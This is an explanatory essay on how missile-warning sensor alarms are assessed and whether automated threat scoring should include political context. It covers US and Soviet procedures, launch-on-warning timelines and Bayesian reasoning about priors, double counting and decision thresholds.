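# Should automated threat assessment weigh political context when judging sensor alarms?

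## How a sensor alarm becomes an attack warning

Missile-warning systems are networks of satellites, radars and command posts that detect ballistic missiles in flight and alert a government before they land. The United States and the Soviet Union built the full-scale systems of the Cold War, and the United States and Russia still operate their successors. A missile fired from one country at the other arrives in half an hour or less. In that time, officers must decide whether to believe the readings on their screens, and a head of state may have to decide whether to fire back.

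Suppose a radar in Greenland detects a group of objects heading toward North America on two different days. On the first day, the two governments are holding a summit and their forces are at rest. On the second, they are in a crisis, with bombers dispersed and an ultimatum about to expire. The radar return is identical on both days, and a computer that assists the operators has to score how likely it is that an attack has begun. Should it give the same score both times?

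A sensor alarm is a report from a satellite, radar or other detector that matches the pattern of an attack. It is a false alarm if no attack is under way. Political context is what people know about relations, intentions and events between states, apart from the sensor reading. A decision aid is software that assesses a threat or suggests a response but leaves the decision to a person.

Military planners also separate two kinds of warning. Tactical warning is evidence from sensors that an attack has begun. Strategic warning is intelligence, gathered before any launch, that an attack has become more likely. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction defines strategic warning as a notice that hostilities "may be imminent". This notice could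 come minutes, days or longer ahead, probably from intelligence sources. Much of that intelligence is political, so asking whether the computer's score should include political context is largely asking whether strategic warning may change how tactical warning is read.

### What the sensors detect

Early-warning satellites look for the heat of a burning rocket motor. Each American Defense Support Program satellite carried an infrared telescope with a line of about 6,000 sensitive pixels and spun once every ten seconds, so that the pixels swept the whole visible face of the earth in patches roughly a kilometre across (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000).

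The main source of interference is sunlight reflected off clouds. The designers chose wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so most of the sunlight reflected off a low cloud is lost as it crosses the lower atmosphere twice. This delays detection, because the same air hides a missile until it has climbed to between 10 and 15 kilometres, which takes a typical intercontinental missile about a minute. Software then discards the slowly varying background and keeps any signal above a set threshold. A further check compares each bright patch with the same patch ten seconds earlier and later. In that time a missile will usually have moved into another patch, while a glint of sunlight will hardly have moved.

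Some false signals still get through. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US warning system after two computer failures produced false alarms in June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explained that the satellites' signals are compared with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, and that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce similar ones. Engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but they would then risk missing a launch. According to the Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated". How to balance these risks is a policy choice. The instruction allows more false reports of short-range missiles in a regional war so that warnings come faster, but it requires "unambiguous" warning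 of an attack on the American homeland. Hayes thinks real information seldom meets that standard.

A ground radar sends out radio waves, tracks the solid objects that reflect them, and calculates where each object came from and where it will land. Clouds and sunlight do not interfere with radar as they do with satellites, but solid objects other than missiles can cause false alarms. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a false warning, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, in Oregon, tracked an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, which led to a false report of a launch and an impact point.

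Because the two kinds of sensor give false alarms for different reasons, each can check the other. A glint off a cloud leaves no radar track, and a dead rocket body has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. Dual phenomenology is the rule that two sensors based on different physical principles must agree before anyone declares an attack. Hart and Goldwater called it a fundamental feature of the American design.

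The rule guards against errors at the sensor but does less about errors introduced as the data are passed on. On 3 June 1980 a faulty circuit in NORAD's communications equipment began randomly replacing zeros with the digit 2 in the message fields for the number of incoming missiles. Screens at the bomber command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more. Officers there concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, partly because their direct feed from some of the sensors showed no missiles and partly because the numbers followed no pattern expected of a real attack.

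### The American conferences

The North American Aerospace Defense Command, or NORAD, is a joint US-Canadian headquarters whose Cold War command post lay inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its commander had to judge whether North America was under attack. Three other command posts shared the sensor data: the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. An alarm moved up through a series of telephone conferences, each with more senior people than the last.

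The lowest step was the Missile Display Conference, which the duty officer at any of the four posts could call. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes what happened inside Cheyenne Mountain at this point. One centre telephoned the sensor sites to ask whether their displays showed the same thing. Another checked the track against a catalogue of more than 4,000 objects in orbit, and a third reported on solar activity. An intelligence centre added any information that might explain the signal, such as notice of a scheduled Soviet test. NORAD's commander then judged whether there was a threat. These conferences were routine, and nearly all ended at this step.

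If the commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its members tried to establish what the threat was and ordered first steps to protect the forces. The commander also reported how confident he was. According to Marsh, he reported high confidence when more than one type of sensor had confirmed the launch.

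The last step was the Missile Attack Conference, which added the president. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that no such conference had ever taken place, and Marsh wrote the same in 1985. President Carter had joined a simulated one on 6 October 1977, the first such exercise to involve a president (National Security Archive, 2024).

In practice, alarms did not always follow the formal sequence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models that sequence as one in which one sensor system triggers a Missile Display Conference and a second must corroborate the first before a Threat Assessment Conference begins. Yet the Mount Hebo alarm led to a Threat Assessment Conference based on one radar, and the alarm of 3 June 1980 led to one with no sensor detection at all. The Pentagon duty officer convened the 1980 conference to close the incident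 and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. It still set off the usual precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming.

Political context could enter this sequence through the intelligence centre. In ordinary times it could help explain an alarm, but the formal test for high confidence was based on the number of sensors reporting. This test became less strict in a crisis.

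### The Soviet sequence and the preliminary command

The Soviet procedure is harder to document. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs it partly from a book by Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the Soviet rocket forces, and describes several steps as only probable.

An alarm from the early-warning system carried a label for the size of the apparent attack, such as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers at the early-warning command centre, and perhaps at the Air Defence Forces' command centre, may have had to confirm the alarm before it went to the General Staff. An alarm of a massive launch may have gone there automatically, before the officers evaluated it. The duty officer at the General Staff then opened a conference call over a dedicated secure network. The call probably had to include the General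 Secretary of the Communist Party, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

If these people agreed, they used portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send what is usually called the preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet system could not physically carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command switched on the channels that could transmit one. Because the command did not itself launch anything, Podvig infers that the bar for sending it was not prohibitively high. The command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if nuclear explosions had occurred and both the leadership and the General Staff's central post were gone.

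The General Staff then waited for proof, which would normally have meant nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch only after that, and they could still decide against one. On this account, if political tension had made a false alarm believable, the first result would have been a preliminary command and a period of waiting. This offered some protection, but the system also allowed the leaders to launch before any detonation.

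### How many minutes there are

Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Its supporters argued that it made retaliation certain and removed the temptation to strike first for fear of losing missiles on the ground. It also makes the decision to launch depend on the warning system. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Barrett and colleagues define launch on warning as requiring an alarm from one family of sensors and "launch under attack" as requiring alarms from two, but in both cases the missiles leave before the first explosion.

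American governments have kept launch on warning as an option without committing to it. Under a Reagan directive described by the National Security Archive (2019), the country was not to "rely on" launch on warning irrevocably, but Soviet planners were to remain uncertain about it. A commission in Moscow considered launch on warning in the late 1960s, and the Soviet Union chose to build missiles that could survive an attack. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch. Podvig considers this a real possibility but not necessarily the preferred plan.

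Marsh calculated how much time the option leaves a US president. For a land-based missile with a 30-minute flight, satellites need about two minutes to report the launch, and computers need half a minute to label it a threat. Radar picks up the missile three to seven minutes later. NORAD's commander takes another half minute to assess the threat, and the military needs three to six minutes to carry out a launch order. That leaves the president between 14 and 21 minutes. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, the same steps leave three minutes at best and none at worst. Other estimates are shorter. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, gives a president "at most twelve minutes", since commanders must also brief the president on the options.

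The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide in Carter's White House, at four in the morning about the Mount Hebo alarm. He later wrote that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

Russia would have less time than the United States between confirming an attack and the first impact. Podvig (2006) compared flight paths and radar positions in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* and found that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first impact. Russian radars are closer to the targets they protect, and American submarines can fire from closer range, so Russia might have both confirmations only 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or even 10. The condition of Russia's warning satellites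 is also uncertain. NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025) reported Podvig's count that only one of six satellites was working, when at least four were needed, but he soon published a post in his newsletter *Russian Nuclear Forces* titled "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet".

Waiting for a second sensor uses up part of this time. The *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett and colleagues (2013) gives ranges for the minutes left to decide, taken from an earlier study by Wallace and colleagues. Each cell shows the lowest, most likely and highest value.

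| Country under alarm | Missile | One sensor family is enough | Two families must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based | 15 / 20.25 / 25.5 | 8 / 15.25 / 22.5 |
| United States | Submarine | 0 / 3.25 / 5.5 | 0 / 0 / 2.5 |
| Russia | Land-based | 9 / 16 / 23 | 2 / 11 / 20 |
| Russia | Submarine | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 |

Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a land-based missile attack takes about five minutes, which leaves a tolerable amount of time to respond. For a submarine missile aimed at the United States, waiting uses up nearly all the available time. Officers already know the political context when the alarm sounds, so it is a tempting substitute for a second sensor when there is no time to wait for one.

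### Three ways to treat political context

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the current American system as semi-automated, with human operators assessing what the software detects, while the Pentagon studies AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data. Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from deciding whether it is a genuine threat, which requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

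Some analysts argue that in peacetime, leaders who know that relations are good will not believe an alarm and will not retaliate. In a 2006 article, Podvig called this only partially correct. A severe enough accident could itself change the political context, and even good relations can suffer sudden setbacks.

A decision aid can treat political context in three broad ways. The software can use context as evidence, so that the Greenland radar return scores lower during the summit than during the crisis. It can exclude context, so that the score is the same on both days and the officers who read it make any political judgement. Or it can use context within limits, for instance by capping how far politics can move the score, or by letting politics prompt extra checks without changing the score.

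## How probability theory combines a sensor reading with prior expectations

Bayes' rule is the standard method in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In missile warning, the prior is the probability an analyst gives to an attack before considering the alarm. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the alarm is if there is an attack than if there is none. The analyst combines the two to get the posterior, which is the probability of an attack after taking the alarm into account.

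The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 5, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, gave the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks this is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is two and the odds of war double. In the trials, which Zlotnick described in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), analysts estimated the chance of war only at the start. After that they judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item, and a computer updated the odds.

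Political context mostly affects the prior, while the sensor reading supplies the likelihood ratio. The radar return from Greenland therefore has the same likelihood ratio during the summit and during the crisis, provided the radar is equally prone to false alarms on both days. The posteriors can still be very different because the priors differ.

### A worked example

This example uses illustrative numbers for a half-hour window, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The radar gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 windows and is nearly certain to detect a real attack, so the likelihood ratio is about 10,000.

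If the prior probability of an attack in any half-hour is 1 in 10 million in calm times, that amounts to about one attack in 570 years of calm. Over 10 million half-hours, the radar would report one real attack and about 1,000 false alarms, so an officer who sees an alarm should put the chance of an attack at about 0.1%. If the prior rises to 1 in 10,000 in a crisis, the chance of an attack over thirteen days is 6%. Over 10,000 half-hours of crisis, the radar would report one real attack and one false alarm, so the officer should put the chance of an attack at about 50%.

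If the odds are measured in powers of ten, the rule becomes addition. The alarm raises the odds by four powers of ten and the move from calm to crisis raises them by three, so on these numbers political context has three-quarters of the weight of the radar.

The false-alarm rate in the example is close to the historical American rate. Barrett and colleagues based their model of inadvertent war on figures from 1977 to 1983, using either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences a year. Two a year is one in every 8,760 half-hours. Missile Display Conferences were far more common, with 43 to 255 a year, or one in every 69 to 407 half-hours. An alarm that justified only a display conference would have a likelihood ratio of about 400 at most. Even with the crisis prior, the chance of an attack would be no more than 4%.

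No comparable record exists for the priors, because nobody has ever fired nuclear missiles at the United States. One substitute is the history of other wars. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* (Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, 2019) uses data on wars between states since 1816 to estimate that NATO faces about an 8.8% chance of attack each year. Spread evenly over the year, that is 1 in 200,000 per half-hour, or fifty times the calm prior above. It would raise the posterior in calm times from 0.1% to about 5%, which shows how much the result depends on the history chosen. But none of those wars began with a nuclear missile attack, so the estimate is probably much too high for this purpose.

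### When a crisis also makes false alarms more common

A crisis may change the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. For instance, crews may make their equipment more sensitive, or the sensors may pick up increased military activity. Whether false alarms do rise with tension is a historical question, but the effect of such a rise on the calculation is easy to work out.

Suppose false alarms become ten times as frequent in the crisis, at 1 in 1,000 half-hours, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1,000. Ten thousand half-hours of crisis would produce one real attack and ten false alarms, so the posterior probability of an attack is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A decision aid that raised the prior for the crisis but kept the peacetime false-alarm rate would still display 50%.

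More generally, if a crisis multiplies the odds of attack by *k* and the rate of false alarms by *m*, the posterior odds rise by a factor of *k* ÷ *m*. In the example, that factor is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100. An alarm therefore deserves more belief in a crisis than in calm times only if the crisis raises the odds of attack by a larger factor than it raises the rate of false alarms.

Barrett and colleagues treated false alarms as independent random events that occur at a constant rate, which leaves out any effect of tension on the sensors. Their model does include a change in procedure, because an unexplained alarm from a single sensor system can reach the president only during a crisis. This has the same effect on the calculation as a less reliable sensor, since more false alarms count as serious.

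### What a second sensor adds

Suppose that a satellite also reports an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 100. The posterior from the radar can serve as the prior for the satellite, as *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) describes for successive measurements of a target. If the two sensors' errors are independent, their ratios multiply to 1 million. With these priors, the posterior rises to 99% in the crisis but only 9% in calm times, when an attack remains improbable even though both sensors report one.

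Independence here means that, when there is no attack, a false alarm on the radar does not make a false alarm on the satellite more likely. Dual phenomenology aims for this, but it cannot remove every shared cause of error. The satellite can detect a scientific rocket's burning motor and the radar can detect its solid body, so both can mistake it for a weapon. Equipment that carries data from several sensors, like the NORAD circuit that failed in June 1980, can also corrupt all their reports at once.

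Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, thought redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a failure mode. In that case the system "may defeat itself", as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018) put it in a summary of his 1987 work.

The size of this effect depends on how many of the radar's false alarms have a cause that also triggers the satellite. The table continues the illustrative example.

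| Radar false alarms with a cause that also triggers the satellite | Ratio the satellite adds | Posterior in calm | Posterior in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.2 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Half | 2 | 0.2% | 66% |
| All | 1 | 0.1% | 50% |

Even a small overlap in the causes of false alarms greatly weakens the satellite's evidence. If one in ten of the radar's false alarms has a shared cause, the satellite's ratio drops from 100 to about 9. Engineers cannot recover much of the loss by building a better satellite, because even one that never gave a false alarm of its own could add no more than a factor of ten. The overlap is also hard to measure in advance. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) points out, in discussing dual phenomenology, that two reports may not be entirely independent unless analysts fully understand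 the sources of uncertainty in each.

Political evidence is even harder to treat as independent. Zlotnick described a large country that threatens a small neighbour, moves troops toward the border and finally invades. By the time the troops move, an analyst has already seen grim warnings, shrill propaganda and military alerts, which have ruled out that the large country wants no confrontation. The remaining possibilities are an invasion or a campaign of extreme pressure, and the country would move troops to the border in either case. The likelihood ratio for the troop movements is therefore close to 1, although they look like strong evidence in hindsight.

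Software that builds a prior from a list of political indicators could easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose there are five indicators, including an ultimatum, a recalled ambassador and dispersed bombers, and each alone would multiply the odds of an attack by four. Treated as independent, they multiply the odds by 1,024, which is enough to turn the calm prior into the crisis prior and raise the probability of an attack after the radar alarm to 50%. But if all five result from a single quarrel, the last four may add almost nothing. The correct factor would then be close to 4, and the posterior would be about 0.4%.

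Zlotnick found two further problems with evidence of this kind. First, it becomes weaker over time. Soviet leaders gave public assurances in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, and whatever weight those assurances deserved then, they deserved less with each month that passed. Second, some political events are causes of an adversary's policy rather than results of it. President Kennedy warned Moscow several times that year against putting strategic missiles in Cuba. Applied mechanically, Bayes' rule would count the warnings as evidence that missiles were on their way, since a president is more likely to issue them in that case. But Kennedy issued them to make the shipments less likely. Zlotnick proposed that the analyst skip the likelihood ratio and judge directly how far such a statement would move even odds.

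### Counting the crisis twice

If a decision aid's score already includes political context, a person reading it may count that context twice. Suppose the software combines the crisis prior with the radar alarm and displays a 50% probability of attack. The duty officer thinks the score reflects only the sensors. The officer also knows that a crisis is under way and that this makes an attack a thousand times more likely, so he or she multiplies the odds by 1,000. This raises them from even to 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

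The officer's reasoning would be sound if the score did not already account for the crisis. The officer cannot tell from the number on the screen whether it does, because a crisis prior with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and a calm prior with a likelihood ratio of 10 million both give 50%. The same mistake could also make a real attack look like an equipment fault, if the software has lowered a score because of a summit and the officer lowers it again for the same reason.

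Double counting can also happen before the software calculates anything. Zlotnick observed that analysts' opinions of a report's accuracy depend on what they already believe. In 1962, those who doubted that the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba also doubted the refugees who claimed to have seen them. Some of this doubt is reasonable, because a report of an improbable event is more likely to be mistaken, but Bayes' rule already accounts for that through the prior. Suppose operators in a crisis expect an attack and therefore rate an ambiguous radar track as ten times stronger evidence than they otherwise would. If the software then applies the crisis prior, a posterior that would have been 50% becomes 91%, even though the radar data are the same.

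### How probable an attack must be before anyone acts

A posterior of 50% does not settle what to do. That depends on the costs of being wrong. Let *F* be the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is one. If the probability of an attack is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

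*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *F* ÷ *M*

The left side is the posterior odds. Since these equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the rule can also set a minimum strength for the evidence:

likelihood ratio > (*F* ÷ *M*) ÷ prior odds

Standley and colleagues call the right side of this second formula the critical likelihood ratio. They assume that detection is certain, which they consider close to the truth for most detection systems. Under that assumption, the main thing to know about a sensor is its false-alarm rate.

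Different responses have very different thresholds. Calling senior officers to the telephone does little harm if the alarm is false. If that harm is a thousandth of the harm from leaving them out during a real attack, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the radar alarm in calm times roughly meets it. For a nuclear launch, *F* is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. *M* includes only what is lost by waiting, such as missiles destroyed on the ground, because firing back does not stop the warheads already on their way.

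If *F* is a hundred times *M*, the threshold for launch is about 99%. In the crisis, the radar alarm alone leaves the posterior far below the threshold, and adding a satellite report raises it to that level only if the report is fully independent. If one in ten of the radar's false alarms has a cause that also affects the satellite, the two sensors together are not enough. But the officer who counted the crisis twice passes the threshold with one sensor alone.

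Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, has argued that setting such a threshold always requires a value judgement. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004), she compared a warning system to a smoke alarm, which people switch off if it is too sensitive. Besides causing disruption, a false alert can therefore do harm that is easy to overlook, because people may respond less to the next one.

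### When the probabilities themselves are uncertain

So far the example has used exact numbers that nobody knows. Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck address this problem for the American nuclear command system in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995). They define a probability as a degree of belief and warn that the figures may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them may be thin. They therefore separate uncertainty about whether an attack is under way from uncertainty about the probabilities used to answer that question. They ask how to treat the second kind while preserving the logic of probability, and how much it should matter when the danger is an accidental nuclear war.

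When officers are unsure of the prior, probability theory requires them to assign a probability to each possible value and let the alarm revise those probabilities too. Suppose they are 90% sure that relations are as calm as they seem, which implies a prior of 1 in 10 million. They allow a 10% chance that the adversary is secretly preparing for war, which implies a prior of 1 in 10,000. If they used only the more likely prior, the radar alarm would give a posterior of 0.1%. If they averaged the two posteriors, 0.1% and 50%, using the original 90% and 10% weights, they would get about 5%. The correct answer is 9%, because the alarm is also evidence of secret preparation and raises its probability from 10% to 18%. Nearly all of that 9% comes from the possibility of secret preparation, which the officers had thought unlikely.

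Uncertainty about the sensor has the opposite effect. Suppose that in the crisis, officers think the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be still 1 in 10,000 or to have risen to 1 in 1,000. The posteriors for these rates are 50% and 9%, which average to about 30%. But an alarm is more likely if the rate has risen, so the 9% should get more weight, and the correct posterior is 15%.

The National Academies make a related distinction between randomness and lack of knowledge. Engineers can learn a detector's false-alarm rate through testing, but whether it will give a false alarm on a particular day stays random. If a decision is hard because officials lack information they could get, it may be sensible to get it before deciding. In missile warning, they have to get it before an alarm occurs, since an alarm leaves only minutes to decide.

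### Deciding when to warn: the Pearl Harbor model

Analysts who follow a crisis over days also have to choose between warning now and waiting for better evidence. Paté-Cornell and David Blum, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, modeled this choice in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) and illustrated it with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

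The model begins with probabilities that the analyst assigns to the adversary's intentions and capabilities, using political and military evidence. It then estimates the current state of the crisis, which the analyst cannot observe directly, and updates the estimate with each new signal. It also tracks how reliable each source is, and counts sources that depend on one another as a single source so that the analyst does not mistake repetition for confirmation. Next, it projects the crisis forward to estimate when an attack might come. Finally, it finds the best time to issue an alert by comparing the harm from an alert with the harm from an attack without warning, given how long the response would take.

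For Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell assessed where the Japanese aircraft carriers were going from the viewpoint of the US Navy's war planners on 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack. There were six possible targets, including Manila Bay in the Philippines and Oahu, the Hawaiian island where Pearl Harbor lies. Diplomatic talks had broken down on 24 November, and there were reports of two Japanese task forces gathering in the South China Sea and the Japanese-held islands of the Pacific. This context raised the probability that the carriers' target was Oahu from 6.2% to 9.5%, and the probability that it was Manila Bay from 55.3% to 85.5%.

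After 26 November, the Americans intercepted no radio signals they could attribute to the carriers. Naval intelligence took the silence as a sign that the carriers were still in port. Blum and Paté-Cornell instead estimated how likely silence would be in each part of the ocean. They put the chance at 80% in home waters and in the open Pacific, 50% close to a target, and 20% near the Japanese-held islands, where American analysts expected heavy radio traffic. On these figures, silence was no evidence that the fleet was in port rather than crossing the open ocean. It was evidence against the southern routes, and each half-day of silence somewhat raised the estimated probability of an attack on Oahu.

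Even on 6 December, the day before the attack, the model gave only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within seven days. Yet it had recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability was too small to see on the paper's graph. The model set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of a surprise attack on the fleet, so under the threshold formula even a very small probability justified sending the ships to sea. It did not recommend the alert sooner because the fleet needed only two days' notice and the model penalizes acting before it is necessary.

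This is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem. Blum and Paté-Cornell call the example entirely illustrative. They found no record of how the commanders weighed these costs, so they chose the values from their own sense of history, knowing what had happened. The date of the alert depends strongly on those values. The priors also matter a great deal, since the model gives a 71% chance of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December with the original priors but 16% if all the targets start out equally likely.

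The example more convincingly shows what Bayes' rule cannot correct. Political context made the analysts' expectations more definite but mostly pointed them to the wrong target. The priors were so far from Japan's real intentions that Oahu would have overtaken Manila Bay as the likelier target only after more than ten days of radio silence. As Blum and Paté-Cornell write, the model "will never inform an analyst that those probabilities" are incorrect. The small burden of taking a precaution made up for the bad prior. A missile launch offers no such protection, because a mistaken launch is ruinous and cannot be recalled.

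### Why leaving context out is not neutral

Radar engineers usually describe a detector by its probabilities of detection and false alarm, neither of which requires a prior. Having to assume a prior has been controversial in the Bayesian analysis of radar signals, according to *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic*. But a decision aid would not necessarily be neutral if it used only sensor data and took no view of the adversary.

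A decision aid does not need a prior if it displays only the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, and the officers supply the prior themselves. It does need one if it displays a probability of attack, since Zlotnick is right that "there is no escaping some starting estimate". An aid that sounds an alert at a fixed level of evidence also depends on a prior, because the formula for the critical likelihood ratio shows that a fixed threshold makes sense only for a particular prior.

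If a false alarm and a missed attack are equally bad, a system that declares an attack whenever the likelihood ratio reaches 10,000 is in effect using a constant prior of 1 in 10,000, which is appropriate only in a crisis. In calm times, 999 of every 1,000 of its declarations would be false. Raising the threshold to 10 million would suit calm times, but in a crisis the system would then fail to declare an attack even if the radar and an independent satellite both reported one and the true probability of an attack was 99%.

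A fixed threshold could still be correct on all days, because the right threshold depends on the harm that errors would cause as well as on the prior odds of attack. The harm from a mistaken response may rise in a crisis, when the adversary is more likely to react to it. If that harm and the odds of attack both rose a thousandfold, the two changes would cancel out and the threshold should stay the same. But assuming that they rise by the same factor is itself a very specific judgement about politics.

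Some leaders might refuse to believe any alarm in calm times, which amounts to a prior of zero. No evidence can change that prior, because any likelihood ratio multiplied by zero is still zero. Barrett and colleagues modeled a case in which American and Russian leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis. This rule cut the average estimate of the yearly risk of inadvertent war from 2% to 1%. The estimates are very uncertain, but in this model half of the risk remained even though crises made up well under 1% of the time. Under the same rule, leaders would also disbelieve a real surprise attack, a drawback the model does not measure.

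A more practical argument for a fixed prior is that people may estimate a changing one badly. In the worked example, a fixed prior of about 1 in 300,000 would be too high in calm times and too low in a crisis, by a factor of roughly 30 each way. Adjusting the prior for political context is better only if the adjusted figure is usually off by less than that. There is no record to check such estimates against for nuclear attack, so the best available test is how well analysts judge the chances of other political events.

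## How NORAD and the Soviet Union let tension change the standard of proof

NORAD combined political context with sensor readings by a method much cruder than Bayes' rule. Bruce Blair describes the method in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile force, and the National Security Archive describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of launch on warning.

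Blair, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, writes that NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. A positive indication from any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment, which NORAD's commander needed before bringing in the president.

### Any two out of three

In calm times, intelligence gave no sign of a coming attack, so the satellites and the radars both had to report one. This requirement, called dual phenomenology, agrees with the peacetime rule in Marsh's thesis. In a crisis, intelligence would already count as positive, so an alarm from one kind of sensor would make two positives out of three. If that sensor was faulty, the commander could report high confidence in an attack that did not exist. This could happen even if the other sensors showed nothing, because in the formula as Blair states it, a negative reading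 did not cancel a positive one.

Marsh's figures give an idea of how much protection this removed. NORAD recorded about one serious false alarm a year. If a president were willing to launch on a single unconfirmed alarm, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. If two kinds of sensor had to agree about land-based missiles, two false alarms would have to occur within 27 minutes of each other, and Marsh put the expected wait at 19,467 years or more. Over a 13-day crisis, the same figures give a 3.5% chance of a false alarm that meets the one-sensor rule and about 1 chance in 550,000 of a pair that meets the two-sensor rule. The second number understates the risk because Marsh assumed that the two alarms have independent causes, but the gap is still very large.

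### When a silent sensor counted as an alarm

According to Blair, the formula not only let one alarm suffice but also treated the loss of a sensor in a crisis as a positive indication of attack. NORAD had come to worry that an unexplained failure might be "the handiwork of saboteurs" or the result of jamming. Strategic intelligence and one dead radar would then count as two positive indications, so on paper NORAD could reach high confidence without any sensor having detected a missile.

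NORAD took sensor outages into account because an attacker who knew that two kinds of sensor had to agree would have an incentive to blind one of them first. A rule that ignored outages would have helped such an attacker.

But sensors also often fail for ordinary reasons. Barrett and colleagues found the outage rates in Blair's book similar to the rates of Missile Display Conferences, the lowest step in the American sequence. The middle figure for those conferences is 149 a year, or one in every 118 half-hours. Even if every real attack began with the loss of a sensor, an outage at that rate would multiply the odds of an attack by 118 at most, compared with 10,000 for the radar alarm in the earlier example. Truly inexplicable outages are rarer and would deserve more weight, but a crew with a few minutes to find a fault may miss even a simple one, such as a blown fuse.

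Corrupted data can raise the same suspicion. After the false alarm of 3 June 1980, Hart and Goldwater worried that an adversary might feed "stray and erroneous data" into the system to confuse its operators. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on the *Russian Nuclear Forces* site, points out that operators who have learned to expect such tricks may judge a malfunction differently. Nonsense on the screen is normally a reason to relax, but an operator looking for sabotage has reason to worry about it.

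Standing down was also difficult in peacetime, according to the post. When the same fault returned on 6 June, the Strategic Air Command again ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

### The case for the formula and the case against it

The best argument for the formula is that planners expected a real attack to follow a crisis. If they were right, one alarm in a crisis could be better evidence than two in calm times, even though relying on it looks more reckless. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the chance of attack was 50% after one radar alarm in a crisis, but only 9% after alarms from both a radar and an independent satellite in calm times. The formula also helped when a submarine's missile left too little time to wait for a second sensor.

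However, a 50% chance would not ordinarily count as high confidence, and it falls to 9% if the crisis makes false alarms ten times as frequent. Strategic warning is also a different kind of evidence from a sensor reading, because a radar alarm concerns the next half-hour, whereas an intelligence warning can stay positive for the whole crisis. If the warning lasts thirteen days, a false radar alarm in any of the 624 half-hours would coincide with it.

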